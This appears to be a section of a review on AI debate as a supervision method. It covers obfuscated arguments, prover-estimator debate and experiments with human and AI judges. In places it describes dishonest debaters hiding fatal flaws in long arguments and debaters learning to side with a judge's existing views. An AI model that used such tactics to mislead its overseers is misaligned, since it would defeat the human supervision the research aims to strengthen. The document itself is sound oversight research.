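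The evidence is a set of examples, not a measured failure rate, and it doesn't include a systematic test of whether other experts could find the flaws. In free-text debates, it was less clear that these arguments helped dishonest debaters, who already had easier ways to confuse the judge. AI systems might also be better than people at building these arguments.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would probably find any fatal flaw. The argument must be either short or robust enough that a few flaws wouldn't make it wrong. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument. Buhl's safety case for debate depends on a solution to this problem. Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making a debater write out the whole argument, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a version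 people can check may be far too long to write, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol in which Alice, the prover, splits a claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true. Alice has to show that an estimate is wrong, so Bob does not have to find the false step.

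1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. Alice picks a sub-claim whose probability seems wrong, and this becomes the current claim.
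5. The debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds, and then a person judges the last claim.

The scoring compares Bob's estimates with each other. His probabilities for the sub-claims imply a probability for the claim they support. If this differs from his earlier estimate for that claim, Alice on average gains the difference if she predicted its direction and loses it if she predicted the opposite. At the end, the person's judgement (1 for true, 0 for false) replaces the implied probability. Alice also receives a small opening reward, which is larger on average the higher the probability Bob gave her answer. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

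Suppose Alice makes a true claim and Bob gives it a probability of 30%. Alice says this is too low and offers some evidence. If Bob's estimates for the evidence imply 80%, Alice gains 0.5, multiplied by the weight of that round. To avoid this loss, Bob has to underestimate some of the evidence too. Alice then challenges the worst underestimate, and the process repeats. If Bob gives the last claim 20% and the human judge finds it true, Alice gains 0.8. Later rounds carry more weight, so that a gain at the end makes up for anything Alice lost earlier.

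In a simplified, single-round debate over the false argument with 1,000 steps, Bob says that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. His estimates are consistent, because each step can be 99.9% likely to be true even though the argument as a whole certainly fails. Alice picks a step and says that 99.9% is too low. She gains 0.001 in the 999 cases out of 1,000 where the step is true, and loses 0.999 in the one case where it is false. Her average gain is exactly zero because she doesn't know where the error is either.

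### The guarantee and its cost

The main theorem shows that Alice earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever Bob does, if she answers correctly, can also answer every sub-claim, and can split the claim in a way that is not too sensitive to small errors. Here ρ measures the argument's sensitivity and d is the number of times Alice splits a claim. The theorem also shows that if Alice answers some questions wrongly, Bob has a strategy that limits her average to the share of correct answers times 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, plus a small error, η.

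With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest Alice earns at least 1/256. An Alice who is right only half the time earns at most 1/512 plus η, so honesty earns her more as long as η is below 1/512.

Bob can achieve this without knowing which sub-claims are true. He only needs probabilities that Alice cannot tell apart from the truth, on average over many questions. The proof constructs these probabilities by starting with a uniform guess and repeatedly correcting any error that Alice could exploit. Developers can't run this procedure, because every correction requires the true answers. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training would have to find him in some other way.

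The bound in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' result allows Bob to use many times more computation than Alice, although they describe the two efforts as comparable. The bound grows with 1/η². For the equilibrium result to guarantee that Alice is right on more than 95% of questions in the example above, η has to be 1/25,600, which makes 1/η² about 655 million. The bound also grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims in each split, because Bob must give a probability to every combination of true and false, and ten sub-claims have 1,024 combinations. These are upper limits, and a trained Bob might need much less computation.

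Bob's strategy also depends on Alice's, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice. The later protocol by Li and colleagues removes this dependence. Its guarantee also holds for each question rather than on average, but the protocol keeps the restriction on sensitivity.

### Stable and unstable arguments

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this restriction "stability". A step in an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. This must hold even if the errors tend to occur together. The smallest ρ that works is the fractional block sensitivity described in the previous section.

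In the earlier example, 66 of 99 papers support an assumption. The claim that most of the 99 support it meets this condition with ρ just under 4. If each of the 66 has a 5% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most about a 19% chance of being wrong.

An argument that needs all 1,000 of its steps has a ρ of 1,000. Its conclusion can be certain to be wrong even when each step has only a 0.1% chance of being wrong, as in the obfuscated argument above. A dishonest Bob could use this against a sound proof by denying the conclusion and expressing a 0.1% doubt about every step. His answers would be consistent, and he would lose almost nothing when a person checked one of the steps.

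The original 2025 preprint defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and a corrected version with all three as co-authors appeared in July 2026.

The protocol requires arguments to be stable only so that it can accept true claims. Bob can still defeat an unstable argument for a false claim. The protocol therefore handles obfuscated arguments by rejecting all unstable arguments, including those made honestly.

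### True claims the protocol may reject

Long mathematical proofs are the clearest case, since one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having debaters prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. They hope, but don't show, that the questions that matter divide neatly into precise ones like these and ones that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. The honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out fit neither description well, because they were in ordinary language but an error in any one of many claims could undermine them.

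Sometimes a prover can find a more robust argument for the same conclusion. For example, a programmer could show that some code works by supplying many overlapping tests, so that the case does not depend on any single one. The prover needs only one stable argument, however many unstable ones exist. But the prover may be unable to find one, and then the protocol rejects the claim even if both debaters know it is true.

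The protocol may also fail when an AI knows the answer to a question but doesn't know whether the sub-claims are true. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident of far more claims than they can prove to a layman step by step. For example, a doctor may correctly recognise a rare disease at a glance without being able to say which signs led to the diagnosis.

### An experimental test

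In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report what they call the first full experimental test of prover-estimator debate. The prover and estimator were small Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They debated multiple-choice questions about long passages, and stronger AI models took the place of the human at the end.

Training did not work. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the prover barely changed. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's sub-claims were barely related to the claims they were meant to support. The estimator gave nearly every one a probability close to 50%, although it could read the passage.

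Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and what training can teach, rather than to the size of the models. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the models were very small by current standards and the largest trained for only 120 rounds. The stronger models' verdicts were also noisy, which made the rewards unreliable. Guan and Hou say the results do not refute the protocol. They kept the debates short and did not plant hidden flaws or measure obfuscation, so the experiment did not test whether the protocol can stop an obfuscated argument.

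## Human judges who cannot see the evidence

Only experiments can show whether people judge debates well, and such experiments are hard to design because the researchers must know the right answer to check the verdicts, but the judge must be unable to work it out without the debaters. Researchers usually solve this by asking about a text that the judge cannot see.

### The information gap

Both debaters read a short story. The judge sees a question about it, two possible answers, the debaters' arguments and any passages they quote. Software checks each quotation against the story, so a debater can quote selectively but can't invent a line.

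The stories and questions usually come from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading test. Its texts run from about 1,500 to 6,000 words, and most are science fiction from the 1950s to the 1970s. Paid writers read each text in full and wrote multiple-choice questions about it, each with four answers. Five people tried each question with 45 seconds to search the text, and others answered it after reading everything. A question counts as hard if most of the timed readers got it wrong and those who read everything agreed on the answer. On a sample of hard questions, the majority answer of three new people who read the full text was correct 89% of the time. Debate researchers favour the hard questions and keep only the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, so a judge who guesses scores 50%.

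Debate is meant for AI systems that understand more than their supervisors, and these experiments imitate that gap by hiding a story from the judge. An experiment that relied on real expertise would need a steady supply of judges who don't know the subject, because judges learn it as they go. With fiction, each new story restores the gap. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges began 91% of debates between 45% and 55% sure of either answer. Khan and colleagues also had a practical reason to use stories. When they asked AI models to debate general-knowledge and mathematics questions, the model with the wrong answer often conceded, whereas a long story nearly always contains something to quote for either side.

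### Two studies in which arguments did not help

The first of these experiments limited the judges' access to the evidence but did not remove it. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to produce one argument of up to 500 characters for each answer, with one to three extracts from the story. The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds per question and could search the story during that time. Over three rounds, they alternated between seeing the story alone, the story with the extracts, and the story with both the extracts and the arguments. Three workers judged each question.

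Accuracy was 63–70% with the story alone, 72–74% with the extracts and 68–72% with extracts and arguments, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. The extracts helped, but the arguments showed no clear benefit. Changing the time limit to 60 or 120 seconds in a pilot made little difference. In a survey of 91 workers, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them misleading.

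The writers had not been able to answer each other, so a second study added a round of rebuttals. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) used 16 judges, the better half of the 32 in a pilot, and gave them up to five minutes per judgement with access to the story. One question was about the main concern of an alien ship that had captured some humans. The right answer was delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer had bounty hunters in place of the masters. Both writers quoted the same line, in which the ship says its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. One writer objected that the story never mentions bounty hunters, but no extract can prove that. The rebuttal gave better evidence by quoting a line in which the ship says its masters only want to question and examine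 the passengers.

Rebuttals like this did not raise accuracy overall. With the extracts but no arguments, judges were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.5%, and abstained on the rest. With the arguments and rebuttals added, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. When judges had a stronger reason to abstain, they were right 66.7% of the time without arguments and 64.7% with them. Neither difference was statistically significant.

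### Student debaters against a lone consultant

Michael and colleagues closed the gap completely. Their 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, included 12 members of New York University's debate team and six of the researchers. Debaters could write up to 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 of quotation. After each round the judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer, and decided whether to continue. Debates had no time limit, but the scoring rewarded accurate probabilities and deducted a little for each extra round.

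Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, in which a single person argued for a randomly assigned answer. If the two methods were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. With samples this size, the true gap could be close to zero or as large as 20 percentage points. The comparison was also imperfectly controlled, because the researchers designed the consultancies in June 2023, four months after the debates began, and the mix of participants changed. After adjusting for differences between judges, the result was barely significant (p = 0.049).

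Judges saw less of the story in debates than in consultancies (3.5% on average, compared with 5.8%), so the amount of text revealed does not explain debate's advantage. In consultancy, judges had no one to present the evidence for the other side. Consultants arguing for the wrong answer deceived them 40% of the time, and in about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal the key passage.

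The team also ran 163 sessions with GPT-4 in place of the human experts and found no advantage for debate. Judges were right in 78% of the AI debates and 80% of the AI consultancies. GPT-4 kept repeating quotations and was unconvincing when it argued for a wrong answer. Judges were right more often when an AI consultant argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%).

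### AI debaters and trained human judges

A few months later, Khan and colleagues got a positive result with AI debaters. They used GPT-4-Turbo, OpenAI's strongest model at the time. Debates lasted three rounds. For each turn, the model wrote 16 drafts, and another copy, which could not see the story, picked the most persuasive one.

The researchers trained 30 judges and kept 21, choosing them by how well they agreed with each other and explained their verdicts. After five weeks of trial runs, each judge had four weeks to complete 47 questions, and the team collected 953 judgements. Every judge worked under all the conditions. In some they read a finished transcript, and in others they put their own questions to the debaters or the consultant.

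| Who judged | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Human judges did better with debate than with consultancy, and the advantage was clear when they read finished transcripts (p = 0.001) but borderline when they could ask questions (p = 0.048). The 60% for people without help comes from a separate run with 24 other questions, so it is only roughly comparable. The 953 judgements cover just 47 questions, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests. The AI judge also did better with debate on a larger set of 400 questions, but it still scored well below the 92.5% it reached when it could read the story.

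Human judges in these debates could also tell fairly well when they were right. When the researchers kept only verdicts from finished transcripts in which the judge was at least 75% confident, they retained 65% of the questions and accuracy rose to 94%. Michael and colleagues found more overconfidence at the top of the confidence scale, where judges who were at least 95% sure were right 88% of the time.

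### Do more persuasive debaters help?

Training rewards a debater for persuading the judge, so it matters whether persuasive debaters lead judges towards the truth. Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters of varying skill from four language models. They strengthened some by choosing among several drafts, and others by having the model revise its argument after criticism. The debaters competed in a tournament with an AI judge, and each received an Elo rating, the measure of skill used in chess.

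Debaters were more persuasive when they had the right answer, and this advantage grew with their rating. When debaters argued against copies of themselves on new questions, the AI judge chose the right answer more often if the debaters had higher ratings. Consultancy showed the opposite trend, because optimisation helped consultants more when they argued for the wrong answer.

The evidence from human judges is more limited. In 519 further judgements, people were less accurate with each of two weaker AI debaters than with the strongest one. They were about equally accurate with the two weaker debaters, though the AI judges had rated one far above the other, so people and AI models may differ in what persuades them. Michael and colleagues found a similar pattern when they replaced GPT-4 with skilled humans. Accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debate and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy, but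 neither change was statistically significant.

True answers may also have had an advantage because developers had already trained all these models to be helpful and honest, which makes them better at arguing for the truth. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether the result would hold for a deceptive model. They also selected among a model's drafts without training it to win, so the experiment did not test what happens when a model can search for a judge's weaknesses over many thousands of debates.

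### Why the results differ

The experiments with null and positive results differed in several ways at once.

| Study | What the judge saw of the story | Exchange | Judges' preparation | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | All of it, for 90 seconds | One argument each | Short reading test | Extracts without arguments; story alone |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | All of it, for up to 5 minutes | Argument and rebuttal | Pilot, best half kept | Extracts without arguments |
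| Michael and colleagues | Quotations only | Until the judge stopped | Feedback after every session | Consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues | Quotations only | Three rounds | Weeks of training and trials | Consultancy; no help |

Michael and colleagues credit their longer debates, the judge's questions and the wider information gap. They reason that lying is riskier for a debater who may always face another round. Later results cast doubt on the first two explanations. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could ask questions, and that AI judges did best after only one or two rounds. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a follow-up from Michael's group, AI judges were as accurate after one turn as after two. People may benefit more from a long exchange than AI judges do, but nobody has tested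 this directly.

Quotation checking doesn't explain the difference either, because the extracts in the Parrish studies were also genuine, and clicking on one took the judge to that place in the story. Practice may have helped. The first study's crowdworkers improved by about four percentage points as they gained experience, and the better half of Michael's judges each answered correctly in at least 90% of human debates. No experiment has compared trained and untrained judges on the same debates.

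That leaves the judge's access to the story and the choice of comparison. A judge who can search the story needs the debaters less. More importantly, Parrish and colleagues included the same extracts in the comparison condition, so they tested whether arguments add anything to well-chosen evidence. The human experiments with positive results instead compared two opposed experts with a single expert, and the experts argued and quoted in both conditions.

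Khan and colleagues tried separating quotes from arguments with an AI judge. The judge was most accurate when debaters could only quote, less accurate when they could quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. Debaters with the wrong answer made better use of free prose than those with the right one. In the first Parrish study, people also did best with extracts and no arguments. The null and positive results are therefore compatible. Judges seem to benefit when opposing sides pick out real evidence, but it is much less certain that they benefit from the debaters' arguments about it.

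### When there is nothing to quote

This matters because many questions people might ask an advanced AI system have no agreed text to quote from. In a survey of 16 of Khan's judges, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. The test itself may encourage this. *L-Eval* (2023), a set of tests for models that read long documents, reused part of QuALITY and found that most of the questions could be solved by extracting paragraphs. The careful readers who checked QuALITY said that only about a quarter of the hard questions needed a third or more of the text.

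A story also makes lies unusually easy to expose. If a debater claims that the captain never left the ship, a single quoted line can refute it. The physics debaters in the previous section had no text to quote, and their dishonest opponents could build arguments in which nobody could find the mistake. Michael and colleagues did not find such obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem in their debates about stories, but they note that the physics debates lacked quoted evidence, among other differences. Even with a story, some true answers are hard to support with quotes. Khan and colleagues found this problem in 26% of the debates that their human judges got wrong.

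They accept the limitation. Without checked quotations, they write, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was true, and the judge could not detect it. They expect useful forms of debate to rely on verifiable evidence, such as trusted publications, simulations or experimental data. Michael and colleagues similarly suggest letting debaters run computer code or propose experiments. But both teams see cases that this would not cover, such as when an AI system may have learned a pattern from millions of examples and have no passage to cite for it.

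### An adviser who is wrong half the time

The other weakness is that debate was compared with consultancy, which is easier to beat than an ordinary AI assistant because the consultant has the wrong answer half the time. In Michael's study, judges were right about 60% of the time when a human consultant had the wrong answer, so an overall accuracy of 74% implies about 88% when the consultant had the right one. If consultants had been right nine times in ten and judges had reacted in the same way, accuracy would have been about 85%, roughly the same as with debate. Judges who knew the consultant's record would have done better still. Debate's ten-point advantage therefore depends on how often the adviser is wrong. This calculation doesn't show which method would win, though, because a judge who knew that one debater's answer came from a usually reliable source could use that information too.

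Michael and colleagues point out that when the consultant has an even chance of being wrong, judges start from the same point in consultancy as in debate. They also intended consultancy as a worst case. If developers knew that a system was right 90% of the time on questions nobody could check, they would need debate less.

A stronger comparison is double consultancy, in which the judge hears a separate case for each answer but the two advocates never respond to each other. When each advocate speaks only once, this looks the same to the judge as a debate. In the follow-up from Michael's group, AI judges still reached more accurate verdicts with models trained to win debates than with models trained as consultants, which suggests that training against an opponent improved the models' arguments. The experiment did not test whether the same is true for human judges.

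### Later views of the design

Researchers still hide the story from the judge. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) justifies this by saying that it forces the judge to decide "solely based on the quality of the arguments". That is an overstatement, because judges also rely heavily on quotations from the story.

Others have been more critical. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind calls the judge in these experiments "artificially limited" and notes that, without the information gap, debate did not significantly outperform asking a weak AI judge directly. It adds that debate should improve most on ordinary human feedback when AI systems can explore a large and complex range of possible outputs. A question with two answers supplied in advance is a poor example of such a task. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate,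 but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues dropped the hidden text and had a strong model debate before people with no expertise in the subject. They argue that privileged information is only one kind of advantage, and that a more capable debater may also be more persuasive.

In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael called the hidden story a "proxy setting", used because repeatable tests of supervision are hard to devise, and acknowledged that his own positive result covered only one domain. He also criticised part of the evidence on persuasiveness, saying that the AI judge used by Khan and colleagues believed consultants about 90% of the time, which made consultancy look worse than it should. His group's follow-up used a better-calibrated judge and still found that stronger debaters made verdicts more accurate.

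The larger gap Michael identified is that more accurate verdicts may not make models more truthful. In training, both debaters may defend wrong answers, and researchers have hardly studied how a judge should choose between them to make the model more truthful. He expected that making debate competitive would take as much investment in human feedback as developers already put into RLHF.

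## Human judges who start with an opinion

In the experiments with hidden stories, nearly every judge began undecided. Real supervisors will often have an opinion before a debate starts, which makes their verdicts harder to interpret. If 70% of judges reach the right verdict, but 70% would have given the right answer anyway, the debate may have achieved nothing. The total can also hide harm, because it stays the same when ten judges switch from the right answer to the wrong one and ten others switch from wrong to right.

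Two studies accounted for judges' existing opinions by asking each judge the question before and after the debate, which shows who changed their mind and in which direction. They also grouped judges by their beliefs about the wider subject.

### Contested claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people have firm opinions. Experts had checked the claims against scientific papers. One was about whether homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks. The researchers selected 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics from a survey of 650 Americans. The sceptics thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work.

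Each judge marked a claim true or false and gave a confidence level. The judge then spent three rounds questioning either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and answered again. The AI advisers could cite both reliable and unreliable web pages, but the judges could rely only on the advisers' arguments. There were 448 sessions with debaters and 448 with a consultant.

Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The gain from debate was about seven points for both mainstream judges and sceptics. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate helped mainstream judges more, but this is based on comparing final accuracy in debate with final accuracy in consultancy. Accuracy was higher in debate by 15.2 points for mainstream judges and by 4.7 points for sceptics, and the 4.7-point gap is not statistically significant. The gaps differ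 because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate.

Consultancy did the most damage when the judge was right at first and the consultant argued for the wrong answer. Only 40% of mainstream judges and 61% of sceptics still had the right answer afterwards. In a debate, the other debater defended the right answer. Among mainstream judges, debate overturned about 13% of right first answers and corrected about 43% of wrong ones. Judges who were surer of a wrong answer were less likely to change it. After a debate, a third of those who were at least 70% sure changed their answer, compared with 62% of those who were less than 40% sure.

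Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic. The Brier score averages the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. A judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335.

The comparison with consultancy is flawed because the consultancies came first, and the researchers then picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Some of debate's ten-point advantage may therefore come from better and more practised judges. That can't explain the rise from 63.2% to 70.1%, since both figures are for the same people, before and after debate, but less careful judges might have gained less.

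The belief groups also mattered less than expected. Before the debates, sceptics judged 62.0% of claims correctly and mainstream judges 64.2%, so a person's general view of the pandemic did little to predict whether they would get a particular claim wrong. The version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, adds claims about climate change and reports that debate had an advantage of 4 to 10 points over consultancy across the two subjects.

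### Unfamiliar science

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published a study using questions on which a false general belief would lead people to a false specific answer. They picked ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, including nuclear fusion, mirror-image molecules and pictures of black holes. For each topic they wrote a true and a false general statement, then ten pairs of narrower statements consistent with them. For example, someone who thinks nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will tend to believe that US policy in the 1970s amounted to research that led nowhere. In fact, the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the ban held back an existing market.

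Participants first chose between the general statements. The researchers kept roughly equal numbers of people who chose correctly and incorrectly, dropping responses at random from the larger group where necessary. Participants then chose between two specific statements, read a debate about them, and chose again. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, and each had three turns of up to 100 words. The debaters had no hidden text and did not know what the judge believed. The researchers analysed 507 human decisions across five conditions, and each person judged only one debate or consultancy.

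Of the 92 people who read a debate and answered alone, 41.3% were right beforehand and 57.6% afterwards (p = .028, corrected for multiple tests). Nineteen switched to the right answer and four switched away from it. Among the 80 people in consultancy, accuracy barely changed, going from 51.25% to 48.75%. Yet consultancy raised average confidence more than debate did, from 57% to 73% compared with 58% to 68%.

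The table gives accuracy before and after for each belief group in the two studies.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| COVID-19 claims, sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Science claims, right general belief | 61.7% → 70.2% | 60.4% → 58.3% |
| Science claims, wrong general belief | 20.0% → 44.4% | 37.5% → 34.4% |

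### How much debate helped

The 16-point gain in the science experiment is partly due to a low starting point. Some of this was by design, since half the judges held the wrong general belief and the researchers had made the false statements plausible. But the debate group also started lower than the other four groups, which all began between 50% and 52%.

Two of those groups read and judged debates in the same way before discussing them with others. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% (127 people) and from 50.5% to 54.3% (105 people), but neither change was statistically significant on its own. Across all three groups (324 people), accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 people switching to the right answer and 25 switching away from it. A split this uneven would rarely happen by chance, so the effect is probably real, but ten percentage points is a better estimate of its size than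 sixteen.

A final accuracy of 58.6% is still modest compared with the 90% that OpenAI's experiments with human debaters had aimed for. The advantage over consultancy is also uncertain. In groups this small, chance could explain the gap between the final scores of 57.6% for debate and 48.75% for consultancy. The difference in length could also have contributed, since judges could read up to 600 words of argument in a debate but only 300 in a consultancy.

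The results for each belief group matter more for training. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, an honest debater who wins 57.6% of the time averages 0.15 per debate. With judges who held the wrong general belief, the honest debater wins only 44.4% of the time and averages −0.11. These judges improved more than any others, but their accuracy stayed below 50% in every condition of the study, so training on their verdicts alone would still reward the false answer. The overall score therefore depends on the mix of judges. If four in five had held the right general belief, the same group results would give a final accuracy of about 65%.

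Each person judged only one debate, so earlier debates couldn't influence later judgments, as they could have in the COVID-19 study. But this also meant that every judge was a beginner, whereas Khan's judges had weeks of practice, so trained judges might do better. The questions were short and factual, and debates that require long chains of reasoning could give quite different results. No outside expert checked the statements.

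Judges changed their minds at similar rates in the two studies. In the three science groups combined, debate corrected 35% of wrong first answers and overturned 16% of right ones, compared with 43% and 13% among mainstream judges in the COVID-19 study. The similarity is a little surprising, because people had strong opinions about the pandemic and weak ones about mirror molecules. Much of the difference in final accuracy between the studies reflects what judges knew at the start.

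Neither study compared debate with an ordinary assistant that chooses its own answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) uses that kind of advice as its baseline and tests the effect of adding something to it. The debaters in the human experiments also didn't know their judges' opinions, so the experiments didn't test the risk that debaters trained to win could learn to choose the side their judge already favors. In an earlier study by Carro's group, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), models that could pick a side on subjective questions tended to pick the one that suited the judge's persona, even when it conflicted with the models' previously measured opinions.

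### Effects on related beliefs

A debate might change a judge's answer to one question without changing the judge's other beliefs. Carro and colleagues tested this with another 89 people, who read a debate about one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. For example, after reading about the ban on supersonic passenger flights, a judge might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. A judge who had learned that supersonic airliners existed would probably get this right, but one who had learned only that there was a ban might not.

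Accuracy rose from 50.56% on the first question, before the debate, to 58.43% on the second, after it. The whole rise came from people with the wrong general belief, whose accuracy went from 31% to 48%. Overall accuracy after the debate was close to the 57.6% for people who answered the same question twice, and the researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to a different question.

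The evidence for that is weak. The rise was not statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval for the final figure runs from 49% to 67%, which includes the accuracy expected from guessing. The two questions were different, so the second may have been easier for some people. The instructions to the debaters also favoured carry-over. Each debater had to argue in line with the general statement on its side, so in the sample debate about the ban, the honest debater told the judge that Concorde had entered commercial service. An ordinary debate might never mention the general point.

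Whether a debate also changes a judge's related beliefs matters because many debates will cover overlapping subjects. If only the disputed belief changes, a judge could accept that the United States banned supersonic airliners, still believe that none ever flew, and contradict the first verdict in the next debate. If related beliefs changed too, verdicts about facts would be more consistent with each other, but a judge misled on one question would carry the error into related ones.

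### Panels of human judges

Some researchers hope that juries will protect debate from the errors of individual judges. Carro and colleagues tested voting without collecting new data, by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 panels of three, whose members never met. The majority answer was right in 43.1% of panels before the debate and 62.5% after it. When the researchers gave more weight to confident members, accuracy was 45.8% before the debate and 65.3% after it (p = .028), the highest accuracy after the debate for any arrangement of human judges in the study.

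Much of this is simple arithmetic. If each of three judges is right 58.6% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 63% of the time. Weighting votes by confidence made only two more panels out of 72 correct. Weighting can help only if confident judges are right more often, as they were here. Of the people who were at least 75% sure after a debate, 74% were right, compared with 61% of everyone in that analysis.

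Voting amplifies whatever tendency the panel members share, so it can't correct for a badly chosen panel. Under weighted voting, panels in which most members held the right general belief reached 86.1% accuracy, while those in which most held the wrong one reached 44.4%.

Discussion did not significantly improve accuracy either. In one condition, small groups talked in a chat room with a neutral coordinator for three to ten minutes after the debate. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. In another, each person deliberated with two AI models that took opposite sides, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not a statistically significant change.

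### AI judges with assigned opinions

Both studies also used AI models as judges. Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o judge using personas based on their human participants' age, politics, education and COVID-19 beliefs. After debates, these AI judges were right 78.5% of the time if the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% if they didn't, compared with 70.1% for human judges and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona.

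The researchers see AI judges with personas as a promising way to supervise advanced AI, but a faithful imitation of a person should make the same mistakes as that person. The personas made GPT-4o more accurate, but they didn't make it judge debates more like the people they described. After debates, GPT-4o agreed with the human judges 67.9% of the time without personas and 66.1% with them. Two judges with accuracies of 70.1% and 78.5% would agree about 61% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated.

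Carro and colleagues tested eight models. The table shows accuracy when the models had no assigned opinion.

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |
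| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's rise in accuracy and Gemma's fall were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's fall narrowly missed significance (p = .068), and consultancy lowered its accuracy slightly more than debate did. For the small models at the bottom of the table, accuracy depended heavily on the order of the arguments. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the true side came first and 27.3% when it came second.

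The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. The larger models probably knew most of the facts already, so they had little to gain. The researchers also tentatively suggest that debate works best when the judge is somewhat, but not much, weaker than the debaters. That would fit the results for Claude Sonnet 4, which may be too close in ability to Claude Opus 4.5, and for the small models, which may be too weak. It doesn't fit the results for the human judges, who presumably knew the least and still improved.

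In other runs, the researchers told the models to hold either the right or the wrong general belief. Debate tended to push Claude Sonnet 4 further towards whichever belief it had. Its accuracy went from 91.4% to 93.4% with the right belief, and from 13.1% to 8.1% with the wrong one. Both changes were small, but the same pattern appeared in all seven experiments with AI panels. People with the wrong belief became more accurate after debate, as did Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The instructions may explain part of Claude's result. The researchers told the models to answer from the assigned point of view but also to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons, and a model could follow the first instruction at the expense of the second.

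Panels of AI judges discussed each debate over three rounds. When all the judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, those in the minority gave way more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In panels of three, minority judges with the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while those with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. The judges who were right had also been more confident. Forcing three-judge panels to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

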